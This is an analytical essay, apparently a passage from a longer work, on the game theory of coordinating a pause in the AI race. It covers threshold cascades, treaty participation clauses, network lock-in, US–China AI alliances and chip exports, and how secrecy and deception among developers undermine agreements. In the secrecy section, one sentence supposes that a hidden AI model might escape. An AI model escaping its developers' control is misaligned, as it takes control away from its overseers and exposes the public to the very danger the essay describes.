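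This is an assurance game with five players. The full agreement is stable without any penalty, but no player wants to be among the first three to join, so the difficulty is now starting the agreement rather than keeping its members.

In practice, developers will differ in how many others they need to see join before they do. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied how such differences add up in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using a riot as his example. A person's threshold is the number of others who must have joined before that person will. In one crowd, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and each new rioter brings in the next until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window,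 but nobody else joins because nobody has a threshold of 1.

Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd does, because two almost identical crowds can behave differently. By the same reasoning, a pause that fails to spread among AI developers is weak evidence that they don't want one.

Among five developers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first mover brings in all the others. If the second threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first mover stays alone. The table shows what happens in this and other cases if one more developer commits to joining regardless of what the others do.

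| Thresholds | Join without a further commitment | Join after one further commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 |

A single developer's commitment can decide the outcome or have no effect. It matters most when it fills the only gap in the sequence, as in the two middle rows. In the top row the others would have joined anyway, and in the bottom row the gap is too wide for one developer to fill. The size of the developer's sacrifice, its sincerity, and which developer commits make no difference here. In the second row, even the developer that would normally wait for all four others would start the cascade if it bound itself.

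Nobody knows the real thresholds, so a developer can't tell in advance whether its commitment will be decisive. But real cascades may be less fragile than those in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individuals' behavior makes the result less sensitive to the exact thresholds. In the second row, if each of the two developers with threshold 2 has a 5% chance each month of joining one step early, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 71%. If that developer then stays in, everyone else follows.

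### Nobody bound until enough have signed

Developers don't have to wait for luck if they can sign conditionally. Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty binds nobody until a set number of parties have ratified it. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause, although researchers know little about how well it works.

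A clause that delays the agreement until all five developers have signed removes the risk of going first. If the developers need to see 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 others hold back before they will do so themselves, a cascade stops at one developer, because the next needs to see two. But each of the five would hold back if the other four did, so the clause lets them all sign without first seeing anyone else hold back. It would work even if every developer needed the other four, in which case a single unconditional commitment would achieve nothing.

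It can also stop free-riding. In the original example, holding back always costs 1. If the agreement needs all five signatures, a developer that refuses to sign gets 0, because the others don't hold back either. If all five sign, each gets 1.0.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that expect to gain by free-riding would agree to a minimum participation clause. In their model, the countries also decide what the minimum is, and the clause holds together a coalition that is larger than a token one but doesn't include every country.

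One reason to set the minimum below full membership is that requiring unanimity gives every developer a veto. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of signing, all five sign only 59% of the time, while at least four sign 92% of the time. But a lower minimum weakens the incentive to sign. If the minimum is four and a developer expects each of the others to have a 90% chance of signing, all four will probably sign without it, and its average payoff is about 0.2 higher if it stays out.

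The clause is also limited because it usually covers only the treaty's start. If a member leaves after the treaty takes effect and the others remain bound, the leaver still gets 1.6. If the agreement instead lapsed whenever membership fell below five, the leaver would get 0. Such a rule resembles one side of an older dispute in the field. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, note that the literature uses two competing ideas of stability. Barrett assumes that the remaining members do whatever is then best for them. On the rival view, roughly, a departure ends cooperation, so the fear of collapse keeps everyone in.

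Barrett's assumption seems the safer one to make about AI. After one developer leaves, the other four can get 0.6 each by holding back together and nothing by racing. They would be tempted to sign a new agreement, and a developer would leave if it foresaw this. A rule that ends the agreement when a member leaves is a threat in Schelling's sense, and it deters leaving only if the remaining members can't call it off.

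### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt development, possibly for decades. It was written by members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. States would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, and require approval for runs above 10²². They would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored sites.

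The treaty aims at worldwide membership, but two states would run it. Its Executive Council starts with just the United States and China and decides by consensus. The Council appoints the head of the other main organ, the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the limits. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's head can change a limit immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other members may recommend amendments to the treaty, but only the Council can adopt them. Training runs that need approval must get it in writing from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

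This makes sense if the main problem is mistrust between the two countries. But inspectors also need the Council's agreement to visit a suspected site at short notice, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own verification effort, with full access to the technical body's information. Any member could also act against a suspected violator without waiting for the Council, which would review the action afterwards.

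Non-members would face something much harsher than Nordhaus's tariff:

- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them, while chip sales between members would normally go ahead.
- If a state nevertheless worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans.
- As a last resort, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force.

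Under the draft, non-members would keep some access to chips, since they could rent monitored ones in member states over the internet. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would then face the same threat of force as any other non-member.

The threat of force is the most worrying part of the plan. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a non-member would not be bound by that promise and might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that an implicit threat would be less effective, and that making the threat explicit allows the treaty to limit when and how states use force.

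They think both the United States and China must take part because neither can stop the race without the other. They estimate that an American pause alone might provide around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries that left the rest of the world free to continue would probably last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. But they expect the two countries together could bring in nearly everyone else through their influence, access to chips and, where necessary, sanctions.

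In Granovetter's terms, this is like a race with thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The two leading states will each join if the other does, and the rest will follow both. No state moves first, but a commitment by either leader would bring in all the others. A minimum-participation clause would mean that no state had to move first, but the draft treaty doesn't set the number of ratifications needed for it to take effect. A clause that named the United States and China would probably work better than a number, because fifty other states could ratify the treaty and be bound to a halt that the leading developers could ignore.

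Thresholds of 1 may be optimistic. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore sketched a gradual route in which the governments first issue a joint declaration and exchange information, then test ways of checking each other's chips, and only then accept limits.

### Counting members or weighing them

The five developers were identical, so any three could form the coalition. Suppose instead that restraint by either of the two leaders adds 0.8 to every developer's payoff, while restraint by any of the other three adds 0.05. Holding back still lowers a developer's own payoff by 1. The two leaders can form an agreement that gives each of them 0.6, and neither gains by leaving, because the other would then race too. A larger agreement between one leader and all three followers would give each member 0.95 − 1 = −0.05,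 so they would do better to race.

A state without a frontier developer can be just as important if developers elsewhere depend on it. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. If either supplier stayed outside the coalition, the ban on selling chips to non-members would be much less effective. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, whose diplomatic status complicates membership, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

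That treaty also shows that a large membership can be misleading. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived these exceptions, but Scher and colleagues argue that it could not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence, so an AI treaty that covered all but four capable states would have failed.

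The number of states that could undo a pause may also grow. In the weighted example, the followers' restraint hardly matters because they are far behind, but if the leaders stop, a follower will eventually overtake them, and the danger will then depend on that follower. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, and far more states and companies could afford it. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, because otherwise an agreement that began with two pivotal members might soon need dozens.

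Penalties are also least effective at recruiting pivotal members. In Nordhaus's model, regions where cutting emissions is expensive often stay out. In an AI race, the leaders give up the most by holding back, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. A ban on chip sales would put little pressure on either leading state to join, because Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips and China is building its own supply chain. The threat of exclusion could bring in a country that depends on imported chips, but the United States and China would have to want the pause for its own sake.

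## Does the side with more users and allies win?

A product or technical standard can spread without anyone promising anything, because each customer or country picks whatever suits it. A treaty, by contrast, works only if its members keep their word. If each adoption makes the product or standard more attractive to the next adopter, an early lead may grow until rivals can't catch up. This is the best argument for expecting the side with more users and allies to win. In the 1980s, economists worked out when it holds, with telephones and computers in mind.

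### How a lead in users can grow by itself

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro distinguished direct from indirect network effects. The effect is direct for a telephone, which becomes more useful as more people can answer it, and indirect for a popular computer, which becomes more useful because programmers write more software for it. Katz and Shapiro also found that if buyers expect one network to dominate, they will pay more to join it, and it may dominate for that reason alone.

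Suppose two AI platforms, A and B, compete, and B's quality is worth 1 more to each user than A's. Each platform also gives its users a network benefit of 3 times its share of all users. If A's share is s, A is worth 3s to a user and B is worth 1 + 3(1 − s). A user chooses A only if s is above 2/3.

If A starts with 60% of users, it loses them to B until it has none, but if it starts with 70%, it gains users until it has them all, even though it is the worse platform. Economists call this tipping. Once everyone is on A, each user gets 3. They would each get 4 if they all moved to B, but a user who moves alone gets only 1, so nobody moves. This is called lock-in, and it has the same structure as the assurance game.

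A coordinated group could move everyone from A to B. If slightly more than a third of the users switched together, A's share would fall below 2/3 and everyone else would follow. The first group would have to accept a temporary loss, getting about 2 each until the others arrived. Without coordination, those same users would stay with A.

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that this kind of trap depends on users being unsure what the others prefer. If users decide in turn, and each knows that all the others prefer B, they all switch, because the first can count on the rest to follow. If they don't know how keen the others are, moderately keen users may each wait for someone else to start, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. In a 1986 paper they found that the opposite can also happen, with new users rushing to a new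 technology and stranding the people who depend on the old one.

Luck can also determine which platform wins, as W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In a simple version of his model, users arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer platform A by 3.5 and half prefer platform B by 3.5, and each existing user of a platform adds 1 to its value. Once a platform leads by four users, its advantage outweighs anyone's preference, so everyone who arrives later chooses it. A platform gains that lead after 16 arrivals on average. The two platforms are equally likely to win if they start level, but a head start of two users raises a platform's chance to 75%.

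In Arthur's model, users choose once and never reconsider, which is a strong assumption for software that people can cancel monthly. The historical evidence for lock-in is also disputed. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived a much better layout. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found only weak evidence that the other layout was better. A market can stay with a slightly worse product, but clear cases of a market stuck with a much worse one are harder to find.

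### What weakens lock-in

In the example, a user on A gets nothing from the people on B. Often some of the benefit carries across, as when a tool written for one platform also runs on the other. Let i be the fraction that carries across. Then A is worth 3[s + i(1 − s)], B is worth 1 + 3[(1 − s) + is], and a user chooses A only if

s > 1/2 + 1/(6(1 − i)).

| Fraction that carries across, i | Share A needs to keep its users |
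|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1/3 | 75% |
| 1/2 | 83% |
| 2/3 | 100% |

The larger platform can hold users against a better one only if the network benefit that doesn't carry across is worth more than the difference in quality. Here the whole benefit is 3 and the difference is 1, so lock-in is possible only if more than a third of the benefit doesn't carry across. Once i reaches 2/3, the better platform wins however users are divided at the start.

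Using both platforms has the same effect. If a fraction m of people use both, everyone can reach them from either platform, so only the remaining 1 − m can make one network larger than the other. The formula above, with m in place of i, gives the share that A needs among the remaining users. If both effects apply, the factor becomes (1 − i)(1 − m). When half the benefit carries across and half the people use both, the factor is 1/4 and there is no lock-in.

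The trouble of switching is a separate obstacle. Suppose that lost settings, retraining and broken software reduce the benefit of leaving A by 1. A's existing users will then stay as long as it has more than half the market, instead of two-thirds. If the reduction is 1.5, they will stay even if the platforms are compatible and the network benefit carries across completely, because B is only better by 1.

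### Do AI models have strong network effects?

The direct network effect seems weak. A person who asks a chatbot about a tax form gains nothing when their neighbours use the same chatbot. Most arguments that AI markets tip toward one developer therefore depend on indirect network effects or switching costs.

More users give a developer more records of what people ask for and which answers they accept. The developer can train on those records to improve its model and attract more users. But many business contracts forbid the provider to train on the customer's data, and a developer doesn't see how people use models they download and run on their own machines. A developer can also produce a lot of useful training material without any users, for example by generating mathematics or programming problems and checking the answers automatically.

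**Developer tools.** Popular models attract guides, software and modified versions that make them easier to adopt. This is probably the clearest indirect network effect among models. The effect is stronger among chips. Programmers have been writing code for Nvidia's CUDA software since 2007, and much of that code is hard to move to another company's hardware.

**Shared protocols.** Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, in 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A company that uses the protocol to connect a model to its customer database can keep that connection when it changes models, which raises i. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, while weaker ones tend to want it. Leading companies that accept a rival's protocol presumably don't expect to capture the whole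 market themselves.

An assistant that has learned a person's projects and preferences over a year is hard to leave, no matter who else uses it. The user can ask it to write down what it remembers and give those notes to another assistant, but this works better for stated preferences than for a long working history.

Business software often lets customers use more than one AI model. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, runs AI agents on both its own models and other companies', according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A firm that already splits its tasks between two models can move more of them to the better one without a migration.

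An AI agent can rewrite the code that connects a firm to its model, run the firm's tests on a replacement and transfer its records. That could remove most of the switching cost that protects older business software. But one of the competing developers may supply the agent, and a firm that has given it passwords, permissions and a role in hundreds of routines may find the agent harder to replace than anything else it uses.

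Tipping looks less likely for models than it was for telephones or operating systems. Switching costs are probably the more serious obstacle, especially in large organisations, and agents could raise or lower them.

### Who uses Chinese open-weight models?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can download, modify and run the model. Most leading American developers keep their best models closed and charge for access, while Chinese developers more often publish weights. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) describes the spread of models as separate from the race to build the most advanced ones. On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, users have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Google's models are second with 83,000.

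Those numbers measure developer activity, not the number of users. One team can publish dozens of versions that nobody else runs, and a closed model has no such versions no matter how many people pay for it. The numbers do show that Qwen has the largest supply of the add-ons that create an indirect network effect.

Developers seem able to leave that supply fairly easily. Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages, is built on Qwen 3, but its developer used Google's Gemma for newer work. Munga explains that the smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, fit on phones, and can handle speech as well as text, which helps where fewer people read. The developer moved from the larger network to the smaller one because the product suited the job better. This is only one case, but it fits what the formula predicts when most of the benefit carries across.

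African developers choose Chinese models for price, access and control, so Munga warns against treating a download as support for China. She thinks these developers could switch if American products were competitive. If so, China's current lead in adoption could disappear within a few product releases.

### Can Washington make countries choose?

The United States and China have also each set up groups for governments to join. The American one, Pax Silica, began in 2025 and aims to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI models. By late June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on AI opportunity, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called the group "very flexible" and cited projects such as a $50 million aid package for a logistics platform in Panama.

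China's World AI Cooperation Organization has a more formal basis because its founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental body, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*. It grew from 29 members to 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Its founding doctrine is "digital sovereignty".

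On 15 August Reuters described a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the statement. In the story, which AsiaOne ran as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the draft describes Pax Silica as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and rules out also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was that "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country then known to have joined both groups.

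In the platform example's terms, the letter would forbid countries from using both networks. That helps whichever side offers more to countries that have to choose, which isn't always the side making the demand. Suppose the United States values an exclusive partner at 2, a partner shared with China at 1, and a lost partner at 0. Ten shared partners are worth 10. If the demand leads seven of them to choose the United States, the total rises to 14, but if only four do, it falls to 8. The demand helps the United States only if more than half would choose the American side.

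It is also a threat in Schelling's sense, because Washington would rather not carry it out. Expelling a country that has joined both groups reduces its value as a partner from 1 to 0. The reason to expel it anyway would be to deter others. In this example, the loss of 1 from expelling Kazakhstan would be worthwhile if it kept at least two other partners from joining the Chinese group. A country with minerals the United States wants can reasonably doubt that Washington will choose to make an example of it.

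So far Washington hasn't committed itself. According to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), it had not sent the letter by 9 November, and the wording could still change. The Chinese organisation's growth in August is weak evidence that the threat had failed, because the nine new members may have decided to join before the leak. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quoted observers who called the American push a futile gamble, but it appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, where such criticism is to be expected.

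Kazakhstan kept working with both sides and gave each a different role. According to Alekeyev, it offers Washington support for American-backed norms and a place to promote them, and offers Beijing an institutional presence. Its national language model came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, while its teachers use OpenAI licences. On 6 November it hosted Central Asian leaders and the king of Jordan for a meeting on AI security, where it put forward its own agenda.

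Other countries may have less to bargain with, but many have the same reasons to avoid choosing. Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that states manage their dependence layer by layer, from minerals to legal norms, rather than picking a single side. A government might buy American chips, run a Chinese model on them and copy its privacy law from Europe. It would be misleading to count that government as a supporter of any one of the three.

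### Why do American chips serve Chinese models?

The US government wants buyers to get every layer from American companies. Its export programme first invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and on 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages. American diplomats will offer them to foreign governments from what Stan calls a menu, with faster export reviews and help getting federal finance.

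From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for single deals that don't include the whole package. That probably makes the programme more attractive to buyers, since few countries want to replace everything at once. It also makes it easier to buy American chips without American models.

Some of the deals might have happened without the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not just to approve sales that industry would pursue anyway. Barrett raised the same doubt about treaties with many signatories. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal that opened the way for exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Large sales like these show demand for American hardware,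 but they don't show that the buyer has taken a side on anything else.

Chips don't keep Chinese models out, because an open-weight model runs on anybody's hardware. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describe how this works:

1. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the cloud market.
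2. Data-centre owners rent computing power to inference providers, companies that run models for paying customers.
3. The providers download Chinese models and offer them alongside others. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.
4. Some of the money returns to China. Moonshot AI requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model and make more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it.

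China couldn't support this spread with its own hardware because, as Feldgoise and colleagues note, it can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. They see a contradiction in American strategy, since selling American chips helps Chinese models compete with American ones.

Whether this is a contradiction depends on the United States' goal. The chip sales do work against getting the most people to use American models. But if the goal is a lead in capability, who gets the computing power to train new models matters more, and serving DeepSeek to a customer in Brazil doesn't give DeepSeek any chips to train with.

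A rule that took effect in November 2026 targets training. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds restrictions on chip exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from that licence if they report as required.

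The bureau also warns that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. This threat is more usable than the one in the unsent letter because it depends on what happens to particular chips, which officials can investigate, rather than on a rival organisation's "expectations". The United States can also refuse a licence without expelling anyone.

### Does adoption buy a lead in capability?

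Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the US Senate in 2025 that the country must win both an innovation race and a diffusion race, as Munga recounts. Winning one may not help much with the other. Adoption can improve a developer's next model, mainly by bringing in money and data, but both work poorly for a developer that gives its models away.

Money buys computing power. If training budgets have to grow fourfold each year to stay at the frontier, a developer with twice its rival's revenue would lead by six months, and one with ten times the revenue would lead by about 20 months, assuming both spend it all on training. Those are large leads, but if an open-weight developer collects only a tenth as much per user, it needs ten times as many users to earn the same. A Chinese developer must also find chips to buy or rent, which American export rules are meant to prevent. It can still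 spend revenue on researchers when it can't get more computing power, but that will improve capability less.

The record so far suggests that the most widely adopted models aren't necessarily the most capable. Qwen has the largest family of modified models, yet the newsletter *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) put open models three to six months behind the frontier. That gap is small, and Chinese open-weight models have gained quickly on closed American ones. Wide use may have helped, since outside developers find faults and publish improvements that the original developer can copy. Nobody has separated that effect from the effects of better algorithms, hard work and learning from rivals' models. But if users alone made the difference, the most widely modified models would probably be in front.

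Adoption has clearer effects on standards and influence. Kazakhstan's AI law makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content. American companies own most of the popular systems, so the government has to negotiate with them over how to carry out the law, as Alekeyev points out. A developer with few users in the country would have no part in those negotiations. Similarly, programmers who learn on one family of models may write their tools and tests around how those models behave.

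A developer's power over its users also depends on how they get the model. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise the price or cut a customer off. A developer that has released a model's weights can't take them back, though it can withhold the next version. Chinese open-weight models may therefore earn China goodwill and a market without giving it much power to coerce. In August 2026, according to AsiaOne, Beijing was weighing limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, which would give it more control but reduce adoption somewhat.

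The two alliances offer little support for the claim that the side with more members wins a race. By August the Chinese organisation had more members than Pax Silica, 38 to about 24, but most of those countries have no frontier developer to speed up or slow down. Pax Silica includes Japan and South Korea, which matter to the supply of chips. What a member can withhold matters more than the number of members, as with the chip suppliers in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

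Users can still affect the race by changing how much a developer loses by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm's progress raised its own profit growth by 2 and cut its rival's by 1. If stronger network effects pulled extra customers from the slower firm to the faster one, those numbers could become 2.5 and 1.5. Profits would grow as before if both firms advanced together, but a firm that slowed alone would lose more. The hazard above which racing stops being an equilibrium would then rise from 1.0 to 1.25. At a hazard of 1.2, firms that would previously have paced might now race.

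Easy switching makes a pause less damaging in the long run. In the two-platform example, if A pauses and loses every user to B, it has to be better than B by more than 3(1 − i) to win them back, where i is the share of the network benefit that carries across. A therefore needs a lead of more than 3 if none of the benefit carries across, which it may never get, but only more than 0.3 if nine-tenths does. Where switching is easy, a developer would lose customers quickly during a pause but could expect many to return after its next good model. Governments that want developers to be able to slow down therefore have a reason to support shared protocols and portable memory, even if they don't care about competition between chatbots.

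## How do secrecy and deception undo agreements?

A developer that could win its customers back after a pause still won't pause if it thinks its rivals are racing in secret. In most of the models so far, each side can see what the other is doing. In reality, companies build new AI systems well before they release them and states hide military research, so the parties to an agreement have to rely on late and sometimes false information.

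A developer can deceive its rivals by hiding its progress, by promising to hold back when it doesn't intend to, or by misstating its strength. Hidden progress delays the response to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between when a developer builds an AI model and when others see it. False promises make developers distrust each other before anyone has cheated. The closest model of this is Fudenberg and Koh's race against a rival that may never stop. Misstated strength changes how much risk rivals will take, even without an agreement. The closest model of this compares races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which they don't.

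### How long can a developer race unseen?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capability stays internal for a fixed time L before it earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the other firm. Both firms start by pacing their development along the safety threshold, and each will race forever if it sees the other speed up.

A firm that cheats races undetected for a time L while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. The rival then notices and races too, but it can't go faster than the cheat, so the cheat permanently keeps its lead of (1 − g)L. In the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2), L = 1 gives the cheat a lead of 0.5 and profits about 65% higher than if the two firms were racing level.

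B(L) is the value of cheating: what a firm gets by racing against a rival that paces for a time L and then races forever. With a constant hazard h above the threshold, it comes to

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + h) − e^(−(1.5 + h)L) × [1/(1.5 + h) − 1/(2 + h)].

The first term is what the firm would get if nobody ever noticed. The rest is what it loses because the rival finds out and responds. Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no more than 0.4, the value of pacing together, and L* is the longest lag for which that holds. For hazards between 0.5 and 1,

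L* = −ln[0.8(1 − h)(2 + h)] / (1.5 + h).

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | One races, never noticed | Longest lag, L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.9, for instance, both firms keep pacing when the lag is 0.3, because cheating is worth 0.382, but a lag of 1 raises that value to 0.410 and the agreement fails.

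In one time unit, two racing firms' profits grow by a factor of about 2.7. If that unit were a year, L* would be about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and one month at 0.6. But r = 3 would then mean that firms value a dollar of next year's profit at five cents today, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the figures in months.

Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats is exposed to the danger it creates. Racing in secret adds (1 − g)α = 1 to the growth rate of its profits, so when the hazard reaches 1, the two cancel and cheating isn't worthwhile even if the rival never finds out. A higher hazard also makes the rival's threat to race in response a stronger deterrent. At a hazard of 0.5, mutual racing is worth as much as pacing, so the threat deters nobody, but at 0.9 mutual racing is worth 14% less than pacing.

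A firm's temptation to cheat depends on its own estimate of the hazard. If one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the second is tempted to cheat once the lag exceeds 0.09, regardless of the first firm's estimate. A secret race also does more harm when the hazard is high, even though firms then have less reason to start one.

Fudenberg and Koh's analysis leaves out an important reason to cheat. A hidden AI model in their analysis earns nothing until its release, but a real developer can use one to build the next, which should make L* shorter. On the other hand, they assume hidden models pose no danger, whereas a real one might be stolen or escape. A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

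Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in embedded evaluators. With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 1, this would let two firms switch from racing, worth 0.345, to pacing, worth 0.4, a gain of 16%. Both firms would have to reveal their progress, though, since a firm that kept its own secret could still cheat.

*Racing to Ruin* supports the same conclusion with a model in which a firm that stops can't start again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. In their example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15 time units, because a firm that stops first waits too long for its rival to follow. Under their formula, doubling the hazard raises that limit to 35.

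### What if a rival never meant to stop?

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help when a firm doubts that the rival ever would. If two firms plan to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster proof adds to the temptation because the firm loses less by waiting for it. If one firm has to stop first, faster news is useful because a sincere rival will see the stop and follow sooner.

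Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop:

| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Both sincere firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 units | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.56 units | Stopping first pays, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium |

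Improving the monitoring from slow to moderately fast therefore removes the only good outcome, and it takes a further improvement to get one back. The bad range disappears if each firm puts the chance at more than about 12%. (Such small chances are enough because the danger in this example is very large relative to the profit from racing.)

In this model, a firm that never stops differs slightly from a liar. It would race regardless of what it had promised, and it never fakes a stop, because news of a stop is always true. A real cheat might close one data centre for the inspectors and move the work to another, which would make news of a stop less trustworthy.

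People playing the leaders of states and AI companies in simulations seem to make false promises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down, and players running companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. The evidence is the recollections of three people who ran the games rather than a count of broken promises, and players risk much less than real leaders do.

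### Does it help to know a rival's strength?

Fudenberg and Koh's results favour openness, while Armstrong and colleagues found that teams could take more risks when they knew each other's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show when this knowledge increases risk-taking. They keep most of Armstrong and colleagues' model but add luck, so the state with the higher performance (capability minus safety) is more likely to win but can still lose. Their decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a small lead matters. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

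When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are nearly level and cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when races are highly decisive. In the case they plot, the switch happens at m = 6, where m measures how decisive the race is. With full enmity, their equations imply that two states that know they are level each choose a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. They take every precaution when m is 2, but run a 67% risk of disaster when m is 6 and a 90% risk when m is 20.

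Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model lies, but their equations can show what happens if one state has a false belief and its rival knows it. With m at 6 and full enmity, the results are:

| True position | What one state believes | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The truth | 67% |
| Level | That it leads by 1 | 21% |
| It leads by 1 | The truth | 19% |
| It leads by 1 | That the two are level | 67% |

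In the last row, a weaker state bluffs that it is as strong as the leader, and the leader cuts its safety level from 0.95 to 0.33. The bluff also hurts the weaker state, whose chance of winning falls from 18% to under 1%. In the second row, a state hides its strength from an equally strong rival. The rival stays careful, the race becomes much safer, and the state that hid its strength wins 77% of the time.

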